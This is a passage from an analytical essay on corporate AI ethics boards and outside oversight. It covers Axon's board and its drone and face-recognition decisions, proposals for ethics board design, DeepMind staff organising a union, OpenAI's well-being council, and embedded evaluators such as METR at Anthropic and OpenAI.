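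Axon staff have a larger role in the council than they had in the old board. The Markup reported that an Axon executive vice president led the council, whereas Friedman, an outsider, had chaired the board. Axon has also described its employee Regina Holloway, who once worked at the Policing Project, as managing the council. In September 2023 The Markup could not find the council's operating principles or any public reports by it, and Axon would not make members available for interviews. The company has since published a year-end report for 2023. Axon has not said whether the council reviewed the armed drone.

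The Jubitz Family Foundation, a charity that held Axon shares, raised similar concerns. It submitted a shareholder proposal to stop development of the armed drones, and pointed out that Smith had not committed to following the new council's advice. He had not committed to following the old board's advice either, so the bigger change is that outsiders seem to have less control over what they examine and what the public gets to read.

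### Drones and face recognition up to 2026

Axon does not appear to have sold a Taser-armed drone, but its drone business has grown. In November 2026 it announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Axon says agencies using Skydio's system have cut response times for priority calls by as much as 65%.

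Face recognition returned to Axon's body cameras in December 2025, in a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, which compared faces with a list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as potentially dangerous and another of 724 people with serious warrants. Trained staff reviewed the matches later, and officers did not receive them while on patrol.

In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) presented the trial as early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate. He wrote proudly of Axon's decision to say no in 2019 but did not mention the board that had recommended it. He said the new council had provided insights but did not explain what they were.

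Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that police and vendors should not decide without legislators whether to add face recognition to body cameras. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said, as quoted in Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. EFF (2025) went further than Friedman and argued that police should never add face recognition to body cameras.

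The trial did not break the terms of Axon's 2019 commitment, which depended on the state of the technology. But outsiders can't easily check whether the technology has improved enough. The board published its reasons for saying no in 2019, while Axon gave only a general account of why it was now ready for a trial.

Alberta's privacy commissioner warned that the police had not received approval for the trial, and the police replied that they only had to submit a privacy assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The software, made by Corsight AI, failed for a week, and the police asked to extend the trial into January. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, in Citizen Lab's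 *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). As of April 2026, the head of Edmonton's police commission expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action. In July, Biometric Update reported that police in Ottawa were buying Axon body cameras without built-in face recognition.

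## Lessons drawn and the outside checks used since 2022

After the Axon resignations, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) tried to turn the failures into practical guidance. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, they asked how an AI company could set up a board that reduces the risk of large-scale harm from accidents and misuse. They worked through five questions, about the board's responsibilities, legal form, members, way of deciding and resources. They didn't recommend a single model because they thought most of the choices depend on the company.

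### The five design questions

An ethics board could advise the directors on strategy, oversee the release of models and research, help assess particular risks, review how the company manages risk in general, interpret its ethics principles, or give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. Each role has drawbacks. Advice to directors achieves little if they care mainly about profit. If the board helps with risk assessments, other teams may do theirs less thoroughly. Reviewing risk management takes specialist knowledge and a lot of time, which part-time members may not have. Interpreting the principles is of little use if the company treats them as publicity. Schuett and colleagues found the whistleblower role very promising but warned that it could easily make things worse.

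The main choice of legal form is between a separate entity with a contract and a committee of the company's own employees. A separate entity is more independent and can make decisions that bind the company, which gives the public more reason to trust it. It could also serve several companies. But it takes longer to learn what is happening inside a company, and few companies are likely to accept one. Employees get information more easily, but management can disband their committee at any time, and they may be penalized for opposing a profitable project.

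Schuett and colleagues thought that most of a board's value depends on its members. They suggested that a special committee should often pick the first members, since a bad initial choice can make the whole board fail, and that members should then choose their successors so the company can't gradually change the board's direction. The company should not be able to remove members for what they decide. Larger boards can handle more cases but find it harder to agree. Management listens more to senior people, which matters most when a board can only advise, but they are harder to recruit. Full-time members would understand the company best, but they need proper salaries and few qualified people are available.

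A board that needs a very large majority could struggle to decide anything, and one that can meet only when the company asks can't respond to an emergency. Whether the board's decisions bind the company matters more. Even a contract can't force a company to obey, and a company that ignores the board faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract. A board without such a contract can still publish its objections, and its members can threaten to resign. The researchers expected binding boards to be more effective, but they also expected most companies to refuse them. The only one they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

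A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage over it. Meta instead funds the Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance, and the board's annual budget is $20 million. Access to information is harder to secure than funding. A company can withhold information, delay it or hide it in long documents, so members may need their own contacts among the staff. They could also hire outside auditors or lawyers, but they might end up paying for work the company has already commissioned.

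This is a good checklist, but it offers little evidence about which choices work. Many of the examples come from Meta's Oversight Board, which mostly judges individual posts. Success at that tells us little about whether a board can stop a company from building a product.

Applied to the three failed boards, the questions give the following picture:

| | DeepMind's board, agreed 2014 | ATEAC, 2019 | Axon's board, 2018–2022 |
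|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Control of any AGI, according to Hodson | Advice on hard cases under Google's AI Principles | Advice on AI products, including some Axon had not decided to build |
| Legal form | Contract, according to Hodson; text not public | Outside individuals, at least one with a one-year contract | Outside individuals with written operating principles |
| Members | Unknown; accounts differ | Eight, chosen by Google | 12 at the end; Axon appointed the first ones |
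| Decisions | Reportedly binding; voting rules unknown | Advisory; voting rules unknown | Advisory; members voted on recommendations |
| Meetings | One reported, in 2015 | Four planned for 2019, none held | Two formal meetings a year, with contact in between |
| Resources | Unknown | Unpaid; budget unknown | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting; staff support from the Policing Project |

Axon's board does best on most of these measures, but it still collapsed when Axon broke its promise to consult the members. Better pay or a different membership would not have made that promise enforceable.

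DeepMind's contract might have been enforceable, but if the only parties were Google and DeepMind, which Google owns, it isn't clear who could sue Google.

### Hassabis's case for influence from inside

Demis Hassabis concluded from his years of negotiating with Google that influence inside the company works better than a governance board. He told Mallaby that a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis.

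He has some grounds for this, since Musk left to help found a competitor and the talks over the 3-3-3 board failed. Insiders also hear about projects early and can object before the company announces them. Schuett and colleagues credit an internal DeepMind committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google's own reviewers had held back general-purpose face recognition before ATEAC existed.

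A harder test came in February 2025, when Google removed from its AI Principles the pledge not to use AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis was running Google DeepMind, so he was about as well placed as any insider could be. He co-wrote the blog post introducing the new principles with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They argued that democracies should lead the development of AI.

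Hassabis may have had private doubts, but he defended the change in public, so he probably had not fought for the pledge and lost. That is a problem for his argument, because an insider's influence protects only what the insider still believes in. It also depends on the insider keeping the job, and Hassabis has since given up his.

An advisory board might not have saved the pledge either, since Google could have ignored its advice. But members with a right to publish could have made their objections public while Google was still deciding.

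In May 2026, DeepMind employees who were organising a union in London demanded an independent ethics body because they didn't want to rely on their leaders' influence. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) attributes much of the impetus to concern about the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. The organisers also want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for instance on systems that would let armies automate killing.

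Talks about voluntary union recognition went badly. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. A union officer complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

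On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that employees would vote soon and that the union would represent 1,200 people. WIRED reported about 1,000.

Winning the vote would not by itself give the staff an ethics body. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts the company takes. The argument has a basis in British law, which requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays when a union wins recognition through the committee, unless the employer agrees to more. The staff would therefore have to get their ethics body by persuasion or pressure. Their best source of pressure is that researchers of this kind are hard to replace, which also gave Hassabis leverage when he negotiated with Google.

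They have also had trouble making their case publicly. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, released her employment agreement, which barred staff from sharing negative opinions of the company for life. In November, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration in London over such terms. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend the clauses retroactively. If it does, researchers who leave will be freer to explain why they left, as Axon's board members did.

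### OpenAI's council on well-being

Companies have gone on creating advisory groups despite the earlier failures. OpenAI introduced one in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT and its video app Sora affect people's mental health. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) listed six members:

- David Bickham, who studies young people's use of media at Boston Children's Hospital
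- Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit concerned with children and AI
- Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College who co-founded a company that makes mental health games
- David Mohr, who directs a centre for behavioural technology at Northwestern University
- Robert K. Ross, a paediatrician by training and former head of The California Endowment, a health foundation

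OpenAI seems to have avoided some of Google's mistakes. It gave the council a fairly narrow subject and chose people who study it. It had informally consulted many of the experts beforehand, and the council held its first session a week before the public announcement. OpenAI also said openly that members would advise and ask questions, but that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not promise them a vote, a right to publish or a say before a launch.

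The first serious disagreement began within hours of the council's introduction, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members objected unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming close bonds with ChatGPT, warned against creating a "sexy suicide coach".

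OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead. Their worry about minors was well founded, because the company's age detection system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of its erotic chatbot, saying it wanted to focus on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to the AFP story *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September there was still no launch date, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica.

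The council got the result it wanted, but it's hard to tell how much it contributed. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counts the advisers among those who forced the retreat. The AFP story mentions only staff and investors, and OpenAI was dropping other side projects, including Sora, in the same week. OpenAI didn't change course when its advisers objected. It did so about two months later, when it had several other reasons to. However, the research it now wants to do matches one of the council's main worries.

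The advisory model is still spreading. In September 2026, OpenAI set up another outside group to guide how it reviews and communicates AI results in mathematics, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two AI companies tried a more intrusive check, embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators to whom a company gives access to its systems or staff and some right to publish what they find.

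Anthropic announced in October that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions to what they publish, but Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that it can't veto publication. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture on more limited terms. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

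METR's first report under this arrangement, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Their work came to nearly 140 working days in under three months, compared with the 32 or so days that ATEAC's eight members would have given Google in a year.

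The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private numbers that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference is small, but an adviser who relied on company briefings would probably have missed it.

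However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR was free to share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The public at least knows what kind of evidence is missing, while DeepMind never disclosed even that much about its ethics board.

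OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Goodfire, which studies how models work internally; and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. They will look at the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI has set out procedures for on-site access, discussions with employees, disputes, and conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

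Each of OpenAI's assessors works within a scope agreed with the company. That may be unavoidable for a pilot, but it lets OpenAI keep a sensitive subject out. Axon's board had a similar problem with the school drone, which it never got to evaluate.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start before they know which standards to apply.

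Embedded assessors can examine internal evidence for weeks and publish conclusions that the company dislikes. Of the earlier groups, only DeepMind's health reviewers had similar access and freedom to publish, and they reviewed hospital software. But none of the announced arrangements lets an assessor stop a company from training or releasing a model. The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent, and the Accord is voluntary, so a company that grew tired of its assessors could probably find a way to remove them.

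The companies also ask different things of outside evaluators than they asked of ethics boards. METR can estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and Apollo can test whether a model deceives its users. Neither has been asked to judge whether a company should sell AI to an army or offer erotic chatbots to adults. The DeepMind staff want an independent body for decisions like these, which an auditor who checks a company's safety controls won't make.
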